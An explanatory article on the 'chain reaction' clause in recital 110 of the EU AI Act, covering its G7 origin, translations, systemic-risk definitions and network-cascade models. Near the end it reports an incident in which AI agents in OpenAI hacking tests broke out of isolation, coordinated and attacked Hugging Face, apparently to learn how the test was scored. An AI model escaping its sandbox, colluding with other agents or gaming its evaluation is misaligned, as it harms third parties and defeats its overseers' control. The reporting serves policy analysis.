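# The "chain reaction" risk in recital 110 of the EU AI Act

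## What does recital 110 say, and where did the chain-reaction clause come from?

Recital 110 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI, ends with the danger that a single event might set off "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects". According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, those effects could extend to a whole city, field of activity or community. A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law and give the lawmakers' reasons for them. The chain-reaction clause is the last item in a long list of dangers. None of the Act's articles repeats it, and the drafters did not define it or give an example.

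The list concerns general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained core of an AI product, which other software is built around. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a model as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market. When negotiators reached their deal on the Act, the European Commission (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example of a general-purpose model.

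Only some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 3(65) builds that term from four elements:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A danger that much weaker models pose just as well does not obviously qualify.
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market.
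3. That impact comes either from the models' reach or from the harm they do to public health or safety, to security, to people's fundamental rights or to society at large. The harm may be actual or reasonably foreseeable.
4. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the maker of a model, through the firms that build on it, to the people who use the result.

Article 3(2) separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Neither definition mentions chain reactions. The closest wording is about spread across the value chain, but that describes a danger carried with the model into other firms' products, which can happen without one failure causing the next.

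### How a model comes under the stricter rules

A model can fall into the systemic-risk class under Article 51 of the Act by having high-impact capabilities, as judged by technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). Recital 111 explains that thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology advances.

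Alternatively, the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and notes in its published answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The stricter rules can therefore apply to a model without anyone showing that it could set off a chain reaction, because a count of arithmetic operations is enough. The question could come up if a provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) argues that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities. But the provider must then show that the risk is absent, without the Commission having to describe a plausible disaster. The chain-reaction clause becomes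 relevant later, once the model is classified as presenting systemic risk and its provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55.

### The three sentences of recital 110

Recital 110 consists of three very long sentences. The first lists some systemic risks, explicitly as examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

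According to the recital, the risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in the model's lifecycle. It also depends on misuse, the model's reliability, fairness, security and autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

In the closing sentence, by contrast, the lawmakers formally attribute the contents to "international approaches" rather than presenting them as their own findings. These approaches have "so far" identified a need to pay attention to certain risks. The sentence lists eight, ending with the chain-reaction clause.

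The chain-reaction clause is an odd fit in the list. The other seven items each name something a model might do or enable, or a way people might misuse or lose control of it, such as helping someone make a weapon, finding flaws in software, copying itself or discriminating. The chain-reaction clause describes the course of a disaster, in which one event leads to others. It specifies the scale of the harm, but no capability, misuse or type of victim. It also overlaps with the recital's opening sentence, since a model that helped to black out a city would already fall under major accidents and disruption of critical sectors.

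### What force a recital has

Nobody can breach a recital, because recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, established this in a series of agricultural cases. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) it held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998) it added that the preamble to an EU act has no binding force and that nobody can use it as a ground for departing from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) it held that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

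Recitals still have a good deal of influence. The legal scholar Davor Petric argues that the Court should be called "contextualist", because arguments from a provision's context are the most defining feature of its reasoning, and recitals are part of that context.

The chain-reaction clause therefore cannot widen the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). If an event could ruin a city but the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities, it is not a systemic risk under the Act, even if it matches the recital. Where a risk does meet the definition, though, the Commission can cite the clause as evidence that lawmakers had indirect harm in mind, including harm that occurs several steps after the first event. A provider would find it hard to argue that only the immediate effects of its model count.

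### The G7 list

The chain-reaction wording is a few weeks older than the recital. It comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, welcomed on 30 October 2023. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on AI developers to commit to applying the code. The G7 had launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to find common ground on generative AI (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*).

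The code consists of eleven actions. Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle of their systems. It lists seven risks to which they should devote attention, "as appropriate", when they design their tests. The chain-reaction clause comes last in that list too. The two versions match word for word, including an apparent slip in the English, "an entire domain activity", which should probably read "domain of activity".

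The remaining items also follow the G7 order, with more editing:

| Risk in the G7 code, in order | What recital 110 does with it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Keeps it, without the mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Keeps it, without the caveat that such capabilities can also serve defence |
| Risks to health or safety, including from system interaction and tool use | Keeps interaction, tool use and the examples of physical systems and critical infrastructure; drops the "health and/or safety" label |
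| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Keeps it almost unchanged |
| Societal risks, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law | Keeps bias and discrimination; drops the breach of legal frameworks |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Keeps it, but puts disinformation and privacy first and the threats second |
| A chain reaction from one event | Keeps it word for word |
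| (No equivalent) | Adds intentional misuse and unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" |

The added item comes first in the recital's list and has its own international source. The same phrase about misuse, control and alignment appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders' statement. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 29 countries and regions backed the declaration, including China. The separate source would explain why the recital refers to "approaches" in the plural.

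Most of the cuts make sense for a law. A caveat about the defensive value of hacking skills is useful to a developer deciding what to build, but much less useful in a description of risk. Other EU legislation already covers breaches of privacy law. The recital kept the chain-reaction clause unchanged, although it is the vaguest item on the list.

The wording has a different function in the recital than in the G7 code. The code is "voluntary guidance" that governments may implement in their own ways. Its seven risks were meant to guide testing, and organisations could decide how far each one was appropriate. In the recital, the same words help explain "systemic risk", a legal term that triggers binding duties. The G7 code mentions "systemic risks" just after its list, in a request that developers work with others on mitigation, but doesn't define the term.

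### How the clause entered the Act

Two negotiating papers help narrow down when the chain-reaction clause was added. The AI Act went through trilogues, closed negotiations among the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the national governments) and the Commission. On 28 November 2023 the Council's presidency sent national ambassadors a compromise text on general-purpose models. That text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defined systemic risk as a potential for serious negative impact on "products, capital and services" and on society as a whole, including risks to national security, public policy and public health. The presumption began at 10^26 operations, ten times the later figure. The draft had no recital explaining the definitions, but it already included a request for providers to help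 with codes of practice "taking into account international approaches".

The fourth version of the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated eight days later on 6 December, contains recital 110 in nearly its final form. It appears under the heading "Clarifying recital – systemic risk", with the chain-reaction clause at the end. The accompanying definition now includes spread across the value chain, and the threshold has dropped to 10^25. The clause therefore seems to have entered the text in the last days before the political agreement, which European Sources Online dates to 9 December.

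It is less certain who added the clause. The paper marks its changes against a second version but doesn't attribute this recital to anyone. Another recital in the same paper, on summaries of training data, is labelled "proposed by EP" (the European Parliament). Since this is a Commission paper, the missing label is some reason to think that the Commission's own staff drafted the clause. They would certainly have had the G7 text, because the EU takes part in the G7 and the Commission's president attends its leaders' summits. But the evidence is circumstantial, and neither negotiating paper confirms that they drafted it.

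Less is publicly known about the drafting on the G7 side. The code and the leaders' statement don't identify who proposed any of the seven risks, and no known public record shows which government or official suggested a chain reaction, or what kind of event they had in mind. This matters for interpretation because a lawyer would normally use that sort of drafting history to work out the phrase's purpose.

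Negotiators left the chain-reaction clause unchanged between the December draft and the adopted Act, but they removed "otherwise harmful" content from the recital's examples and replaced "devote attention" with "pay attention". More importantly, they broadened the definition of systemic risk, which had required a significant market impact through both reach and negative effects on health, safety or society. Article 3(65) now accepts either. A risk of severe harm can therefore qualify even if few people use the model. This suits the chain-reaction clause, which concerns one event with large consequences. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

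Recital 110 still reads as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, though the Act has since gone through one substantial revision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Union published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect three days later. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems. None of its 43 amendments changes the Act's recitals, the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, or the articles on classification and providers' duties. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changes only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act.

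## Which events and harms does the clause cover?

The Act does not define "chain reaction", so the best aids to interpreting the clause are the rest of recital 110 and the other language versions. EU legislation exists in 24 official languages, and lawyers can rely on the French or German text as much as on the English.

The Court of Justice restated its rule for comparing language versions in *On Air Media* (9 October 2025), which Stefaan Van der Jeught analyses in *Comparative Law and Language* (2026). All versions carry the same weight, and in case of doubt nobody may read one in isolation. Where versions diverge, courts must interpret them by the purpose and general scheme of the rules, but cannot deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. The case arose from a mistake in the Romanian text of a state-aid regulation, which had "at least" three years where the other versions had "less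 than" three. One Romanian court had treated the English as the original. Van der Jeught points out that the Court of Justice does not generally refer to an "original" version, so the English clause does not take priority just because the G7 code uses the same words.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The table below compares the English text on the European Commission's site with the French, German and Spanish versions. The French comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), the German from the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, and the Spanish from Spain's official gazette, the BOE.

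| English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| a particular event | un événement particulier | ein bestimmtes Ereignis | un acontecimiento concreto (a specific event) |
| up to | aller jusqu'à affecter (go as far as affecting) | no equivalent | afectar incluso a (affect even) |
| an entire domain activity | tout un secteur d'activité (a whole sector of activity) | eine ganze Tätigkeit in einem Bereich (a whole activity in a field) | un ámbito de actividad entero (a whole field of activity) |
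| an entire community | toute une communauté | eine ganze Gemeinschaft | una comunidad entera |

"A particular event" is one that people could identify and date, which excludes harm that builds up from many small decisions. The clause doesn't limit the kind of event, so an accident, an attack or a storm could count.

The model also doesn't have to cause the first event. Suppose a storm cuts a power line, and software agents built on a model respond with a rush of orders that disrupts the electricity supply elsewhere. The storm started the disruption, but the model spread it and made it worse. The model does have to contribute somewhere, because recital 110 is about risks that general-purpose models pose, so a blackout caused by a storm alone is not covered.

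"Chain reaction" has an exact equivalent in all three translations. It ordinarily means that one event causes another, which causes more. Many failures at once from a shared source (a common-cause failure) would not be enough if none of them caused the next. For a close parallel in finance, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz's definition of systemic risk as the probability that one event sets off losses that pass from one institution or market to the next and add up. There is no evidence that the G7 drafters borrowed from this definition.

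The "considerable negative effects" are those of the chain reaction, so the event that starts it can be trivial. The clause sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, and it is not limited to physical damage. "Considerable" probably does not set a different standard from the "significant" impact in Article 3(65). The next recital also refers to a significant impact on the internal market, and there the German and Spanish versions use the same adjective as in the chain-reaction clause ("erheblich" and "considerable"). Only the French version uses two different words.

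The German text has no equivalent of "up to". Read alone, it could suggest that the effects must be capable of reaching a whole city, field or community. The English, French and Spanish texts more naturally present those as the far end of a range. Reading them as a range fits the purpose of recital 110 better, since the recital gives examples and explicitly leaves its list open. It does not exclude a chain reaction that harms half a city or one that harms a whole country.

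The translations help most with "domain activity", which appears to be a slip in the English. The French suggests a sector such as banking or health care. However, the Spanish and German versions use their ordinary word for "sector" in "critical sectors" earlier in the recital, and a different term in this clause. "Field of activity" is therefore the safest rendering. It includes economic sectors, critical or not, and probably also activities such as education or journalism. Read literally, the German could cover something narrower, such as card payments within banking.

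"Community" could mean a social group or the people of a place. The French and German translators avoided "commune" and "Gemeinde", the usual words for a municipality. Recital 110 also refers to discrimination that puts "individuals, communities or societies" at risk, and there the word must include ethnic or religious groups. It would be odd if the word excluded them in the chain reaction clause a few lines later.

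### Is a chain reaction a separate kind of risk?

The grammar suggests that a chain reaction is a risk in its own right. The German version of the recital introduces its list as "the following risks", and the chain reaction is one of them. Uuk and colleagues (2024) read the recital the same way in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quoting the clause among the Act's examples of systemic risks when they chose search terms for a literature review. This reading also has a practical advantage, because it requires providers to look for events that could start a disaster but that no other item on the list describes, such as an ordinary software fault in a payment service.

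The opposing view is that a chain reaction is a property that other risks can have. A provider can test whether a model helps people to build weapons or break into computers. It can't test for a chain reaction without first choosing something to set it off. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey also led by Risto Uuk, divided the Act's systemic risks into four categories for its participants:

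- disruption of critical sectors
- negative effects on democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with other serious risks to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Chain reactions did not get their own category, and Hacker and colleagues likewise treat cascading effects as one dimension of systemic risk, alongside the scale of the harm, its collective nature and the difficulty of reversing it.

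None of these works argues the point, and commentators have mostly quoted the clause without analysing it. Legal arguments draw more often on other parts of the recital. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), for instance, uses the item on weapons development as evidence that lawmakers were not thinking only of models of human language.

It is more convincing to read "chain reaction" as a property of other hazards, because every chain reaction needs some other hazard to start it. The EU's Code of Practice for model providers takes a similar approach. The clause is still useful on this reading if providers consider whether every hazard, including ordinary technical faults, could spread.

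### Can harm to one city have a significant impact on the Union market?

One city is a small part of a market of about 450 million people. The Act also rests largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support its internal market. Hacker and colleagues explain that this legal basis could support a narrow reading of "Union market" that counts only economic or commercial effects. A disaster in a medium-sized city might then fail the test even if it killed many people. The mention of a city in recital 110 wouldn't change this, because a recital cannot widen an article.

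Hacker and colleagues reject the narrow reading. Under Article 3(65), the impact on the market can result from negative effects on health, safety or fundamental rights, none of which is primarily commercial. They also argue that the Union market is created and regulated by law, with fundamental rights among its foundations. They concede that the wording is inconclusive, since it still requires a market impact in addition to the harm. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) similarly suggests that there may be no real difference between risks that directly concern the internal market and large societal risks that affect it indirectly.

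A simpler argument for the broad view is that Article 3(65) concerns the impact of a risk, and a single risk can cover many possible disasters. If a model on sale throughout the Union could help someone paralyse Ghent, it could probably help someone paralyse Graz. The combined danger to all such cities is plausibly significant for the market, even if only one of them is ever hit. This argument is harder to make if the danger depends on something unique to one city, such as control software that nobody else uses. The case would then have to rest on effects beyond the city, which are easy to imagine for a major port or financial centre.

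### Does a cascade through power or banking spread "across the value chain"?

A systemic risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain. On a narrow reading, it must spread through products built on the model. Other recitals support this reading. Recital 101 describes models in the AI value chain as the basis for a range of downstream systems, and under recital 114 providers are expected to cooperate with others along that chain. Hacker and colleagues accordingly describe the spread covered by the Act as "vertical", from a model into the services and applications built with it. A blackout that stops the water pumps may fall outside this reading, because it spreads through physical connections and the pumps may contain no AI.

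The best argument for a wider reading is the purpose of the Act. Article 3(65) covers effects on public safety and on society as a whole, and it refers to "the value chain", not "the AI value chain". Power companies, hospitals and banks all supply services to other businesses. If harm that spread through those services never counted, the definition could miss some of the worst disasters a model might cause.

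Both readings tend to confuse the spread of the risk with the spread of the damage. The article requires only that the *risk* can spread at scale across the value chain. The risk from a model with dangerous hacking skills spreads to every firm that builds on it and every customer who can use it. Once the risk has spread this way, the damage can spread by any route, including power lines. But the narrow reading is right that the risk must be able to spread across the value chain. If only one grid operator used a model, a blackout caused by the model wouldn't meet this element just because the water supply then failed.

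### How the Digital Services Act uses the same term

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The DSA doesn't define systemic risk, but it lists four areas of concern: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and harms connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being.

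Palumbo finds that the DSA and the AI Act differ less than their wording suggests. The DSA's list of systemic risks is open-ended. The AI Act's definition appears closed, but the phrase "society as a whole" is so broad that the definition is open in practice. The DSA also refers to systemic risks "in the Union", while the AI Act refers to the Union market, but this difference may not matter much either because both laws have an internal-market basis.

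Palumbo also distinguishes two meanings of "systemic" risk. The risk may come from a technological system, or it may threaten a system that society depends on. Palumbo accepts both meanings but argues that the first alone would hardly justify a new legal category. The chain-reaction clause fits the second meaning well, since cities, sectors and communities can be seen as systems of connected parts. But Palumbo warns that there is no unified theory of how digital technology threatens social systems, which makes such risks hard to assess consistently.

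The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a very large platform or search engine includes a general-purpose model. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that complies with the DSA's risk-management rules is then presumed to have fulfilled the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A model's ability to help attack a power grid could well fall under that exception.

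### Four invented cases

The cases below are invented, and whether the clause covers them also depends on when a risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the most advanced models must make the danger significantly greater than weaker models do, although they would prefer a more open rule. This is a middle reading. If the whole category of risk had to be new, very little would qualify, because older models can already assist with cyberattacks and disinformation. If "specific" covered anything that the most advanced models can do, even ordinary text production would count.

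| | Grid intrusion | Faulty update | False bank report | Slow discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular event | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chain reaction | Yes | Not at first | Yes | No |
| City, field or community | City | Health care | Banking, if other banks are hit | Community |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | If the model adds significant help | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputed |
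| Significant impact on the Union market | Probably | Yes, if many countries are affected | Yes, if the run spreads | Probably |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes, if the model is widely available | Yes | Yes, if the model is widely available | Yes |

**Grid intrusion.** An attacker uses a model to find and exploit a flaw in a grid operator's software. A city loses power, which stops its water pumps and trains. This is the clearest example of the clause, though the recital's items on hacking and critical infrastructure also cover it. The clause adds a reason to count the loss of water and transport as part of the harm, along with the blackout. If an older model would have helped the attacker just as much, the case falls outside the definition.

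**Faulty update.** If a provider updates its model and assistants built on it start giving the same wrong dosing advice in hundreds of hospitals, the risk literally spreads through the value chain. But the failures have a common cause, and no hospital's mistake leads to another's. A chain reaction would require a further step, such as the affected hospitals turning patients away and overwhelming their neighbours. The risk may also not be specific enough to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues cite studies in which false outputs become less common as models improve. They see only a "narrow road" to treating such errors as a systemic risk, based on the possibility that people are more likely to act on an advanced model's mistakes because they sound more convincing.

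**False bank report.** Someone uses a model to fabricate an auditor's report that a bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank fails, and customers of similar banks panic. The event and the chain reaction are both clear, and a banking crisis would affect the Union market even on the narrowest view of that market. But a skilled forger could write one false report without AI, so the case for specificity is stronger if the model also runs a large campaign tailored to individual depositors. If the report spreads on a very large platform, the platform may have duties under the DSA.

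**Slow discrimination.** If recruitment tools built on a model give slightly lower scores to applicants from one ethnic group, the group's employment could fall over several years. An entire community would suffer, but without a particular event. If the model's release counted as the event, nearly every harm from AI would have one, and the word "particular" would exclude almost nothing. The harm may still be a systemic risk even if the clause doesn't cover it. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because it distorts hiring and access to credit. They acknowledge that the evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased is mixed, and rely on the fact that these models are more widely used and more trusted.

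## How can one event grow into harm on that scale?

Economists defined systemic risk as a chain reaction long before the AI Act. In 1994 the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, described it as the danger that one participant's failure to pay makes others default, with "a chain reaction leading to broader financial difficulties". Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, cite this definition and two others in common use. In one, a big shock harms most of the financial system almost at once. In the other, a bank fails and people start to doubt similar banks.

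The economist John Taylor's definition of systemic risk is even closer in structure to the chain-reaction clause. *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010) bases it on a large triggering event, its spread through the financial sector "by contagion or chain reaction", and severe damage to the whole economy. Recital 110 has the same sequence, but the triggering event can be trivial and the harm can be limited to one city. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that definitions in finance can be somewhat broader than the Act's. Taylor's, for instance, does not require the danger to be specific to the most capable technology.

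### Contagion, common causes and panic

In contagion, one failure directly causes the next. For example, Bank A defaults on a loan from Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then defaults on its debt to Bank C. Only A has to suffer the original shock. In a common-cause failure, the same shock hits several lenders directly, as when a wave of mortgage defaults ruins them whether or not they owe each other money.

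People's reactions can amplify a single event. When a bank fails, depositors can't quickly tell which other banks hold the same bad assets, so they withdraw money from every bank that looks similar. Those banks rush to sell assets, prices fall, and even sound banks can run short of cash.

Contagion and amplification both fit the chain-reaction clause, whether an unpaid debt or frightened depositors cause the next failure, but a common-cause failure alone does not.

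### How far a cascade spreads on average

If each failure causes R further failures on average, the first causes R others, which cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. That gives 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. Once R reaches 1, the expected total is infinite in an infinite network. Real networks are finite, so the total levels off when there is little left to break.

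The calculation assumes that R stays the same at every step, that each failure hits units that are still working, that nobody intervenes, and that all failures are equally serious. The average can also mislead, because at R = 1 nearly all cascades still die out early and a few enormous ones make the average infinite.

Still, the formula helps show how a city could be paralysed even with R below 1. A city may have only one electricity grid, one water utility and a handful of hospitals and transport operators, so ten failures in the wrong places could be enough. A field of activity with thousands of firms is much harder to bring down, because R would have to be close to 1 or above it, or the first event would have to hit many firms at once.

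### Why a stable system can suddenly collapse

Some units are easier to knock over than others. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, built a model around this difference:

1. Connect a large number of units at random, with z neighbours each on average.
2. Give each unit a threshold, which is the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too.
3. Make one unit fail.
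4. Keep checking the other units until no more of them fail. A failed unit never recovers.

Watts mainly had people's decisions in mind, such as whether to follow a fad, but he put power grid failures in the same broad class. With a threshold of 18%, a unit with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A unit with six neighbours survives the failure of one, because one in six is about 17%. Watts calls the first unit vulnerable and the second stable.

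A small event can cause a huge cascade only if vulnerable units form a connected cluster that runs through the network. This becomes possible when

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ = z

where pₖ is the share of units with k neighbours and ρₖ is the probability that such a unit is vulnerable. Dividing both sides by z turns the left side into a version of R that counts only vulnerable units, and the condition is that it reaches 1.

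More connections can therefore make a network either more or less fragile. A failure can't spread far if units have very few connections, and if they have very many, one failed neighbour matters little and most units survive. Large cascades occur between these extremes. Towards the sparse end of that range, cascades come in all sizes, and small ones are the most common. Towards the dense end, almost every shock dies out immediately, but the rare one that spreads brings down nearly the whole network. In 1,000 trials on networks with about six neighbours per unit, Watts found a single giant cascade, and the shock that caused it would not have looked unusual beforehand.

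If real infrastructure behaves like the dense networks, a long record of harmless incidents is weak evidence of safety. Watts couldn't say whether infrastructure does behave this way, because he lacked data on the sizes of real cascades.

### When two networks need each other

A city's power grid needs computers to control it, and the computers need power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this kind of mutual dependence in a paper that they published in final form in 2010. Their model has two networks of equal size, and each unit depends on one partner in the other network. With power stations and computers as the units, a cascade goes as follows:

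1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers lose power.
2. The gaps cut other stations off from the main body of the grid. Those stations stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The missing computers break up the computer network. Computers outside its main body stop working, and their power stations fail too.
4. The damage goes back and forth until no more units break off.

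The pair of interdependent networks collapses when the share of units that survive the initial failure falls below about 2.46/*a*, where *a* is the average number of links per unit in each network. The threshold for a single random network is 1/*a*. With an average of four links per unit, a single network keeps a connected core until about 75% of its units are gone, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%. With an average of 2.5 links, the pair collapses after losing less than 2%, compared with 60% for a single network.

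The collapse is also sudden. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), an isolated network declines gradually, while interdependent networks break down abruptly. In the four-link example, about 31% of units still work just before the threshold and practically none work just after it.

Highly connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make the interdependent pair less robust, partly because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. The 2010 review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* gives an example in which one failed power station leads to a blackout across more than half the system.

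These thresholds don't predict what would happen in an actual city. The basic model gives no unit a backup, whereas a hospital with its own generator would survive a blackout that stops its "partner" in the grid. Well-connected networks also collapse only after a very large initial failure. One failed power station would not cause a failure that large, but a fault in something that many operators share could.

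### Ten operators and one shared model

Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail that day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If all the failures come from a fault in one AI model that all ten use, the probability is 1%.

The shared case assumes that the fault disables every operator at once, that none has a fallback, and that nothing else makes them fail. The average number of failures per day is 0.1 in both cases, so an operator that looks only at its own reliability would notice no difference.

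Even if the shared model causes only one in a hundred of each operator's failures, the probability that all ten fail together is at least one in 10,000. That is 10^16 times the probability if their failures were independent.

Such a common-cause failure could easily start a chain reaction. The stable units in Watts's model survive the loss of one neighbour, but many would fail if they lost four at once.

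### What general-purpose models might change

The main worry about shared dependence is that thousands of companies use AI from very few providers. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. They also compare eleven features of AI with five known sources of systemic risk, such as interconnectedness and heavy borrowing. They judge that concentration among providers and the similarity of models each worsen four of the five. But they don't measure how similar the models are in practice, and they leave open how large each effect is.

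*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents react to what they expect other agents to do. In the simulation, agents held shares in an investment fund and had to decide whether to cash them in. If too many did, the fund could fail. Some agents learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning, and others were large language models.

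All the Q-learning agents cashed in, even when the fund was sound enough to survive. Cashing in paid a small, certain amount, while staying sometimes paid nothing, and each bad outcome lowered the agents' estimate of the value of staying. The language models never cashed in when the fund was strong. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, where the best choice depends on what everyone else does, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations and acted unpredictably. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' expectations converged and they took the same action.

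These results give mixed support to the chain-reaction clause. The agents that caused the worst runs were not general-purpose models. The language models were general-purpose, but being identical was not enough to make them act in the same way. This weakens the simplest version of the argument about similar models, although a stylised game with one fund cannot show how they would behave in a real panic.

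Speed is a more immediate concern. In its formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (June 2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) explains that advanced AI models can now turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. Developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. The ESRB also raised its threat level from "elevated" to "severe", according to Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector*.

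The warning describes how defence could make matters worse. If AI uncovers too many serious flaws at once, banks may have to choose between leaving some unfixed and installing fixes with less testing, which can itself cause outages. The ESRB also expects AI to strengthen defences, but only gradually over the next few years.

If an AI system had access to physical systems, a software fault could spread to power or water supplies. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that if an AI system running an energy grid or telecoms network failed, it could stop digital payments and quickly cause a financial crisis. The scenario is plausible and combines contagion with the mutual dependence in Buldyrev's model, but they don't estimate its probability.

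### CrowdStrike and Hugging Face

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Cecchetti and colleagues, who misdate the outage to 2025, use it as an example of the danger of relying on few suppliers. Staff had to repair each computer by hand, so recovery was much slower than the spread of the fault.

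The outage had a clear starting event and was large enough to interest regulators, but it falls outside the chain-reaction clause because no general-purpose AI model was involved. The crashes were also a common-cause failure, meaning that the computers all failed from the same cause and didn't crash one another. Any chain reaction came afterwards, when a crashed computer stopped a service that other organisations needed.

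The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved general-purpose models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

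The agents clearly influenced each other. More than 50 joined the exchange within hours of the first message, and one agent later handed out hundreds of assignments. METR, an independent evaluator, sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their records also missed a small part of the activity.

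The damage from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident stayed far below the scale described in the chain-reaction clause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its own customers' data and services were unaffected, and that the models in the test lacked the safeguards of its public products.

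So the incident is good evidence that agents can draw one another into harmful behaviour, but not that the harm then spreads through society. The incident could have been worse, because other developers build on what Hugging Face distributes. The company found that its published software was clean, but Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove the agents lacked the access to alter it.

### Do safeguards stop most cascades?

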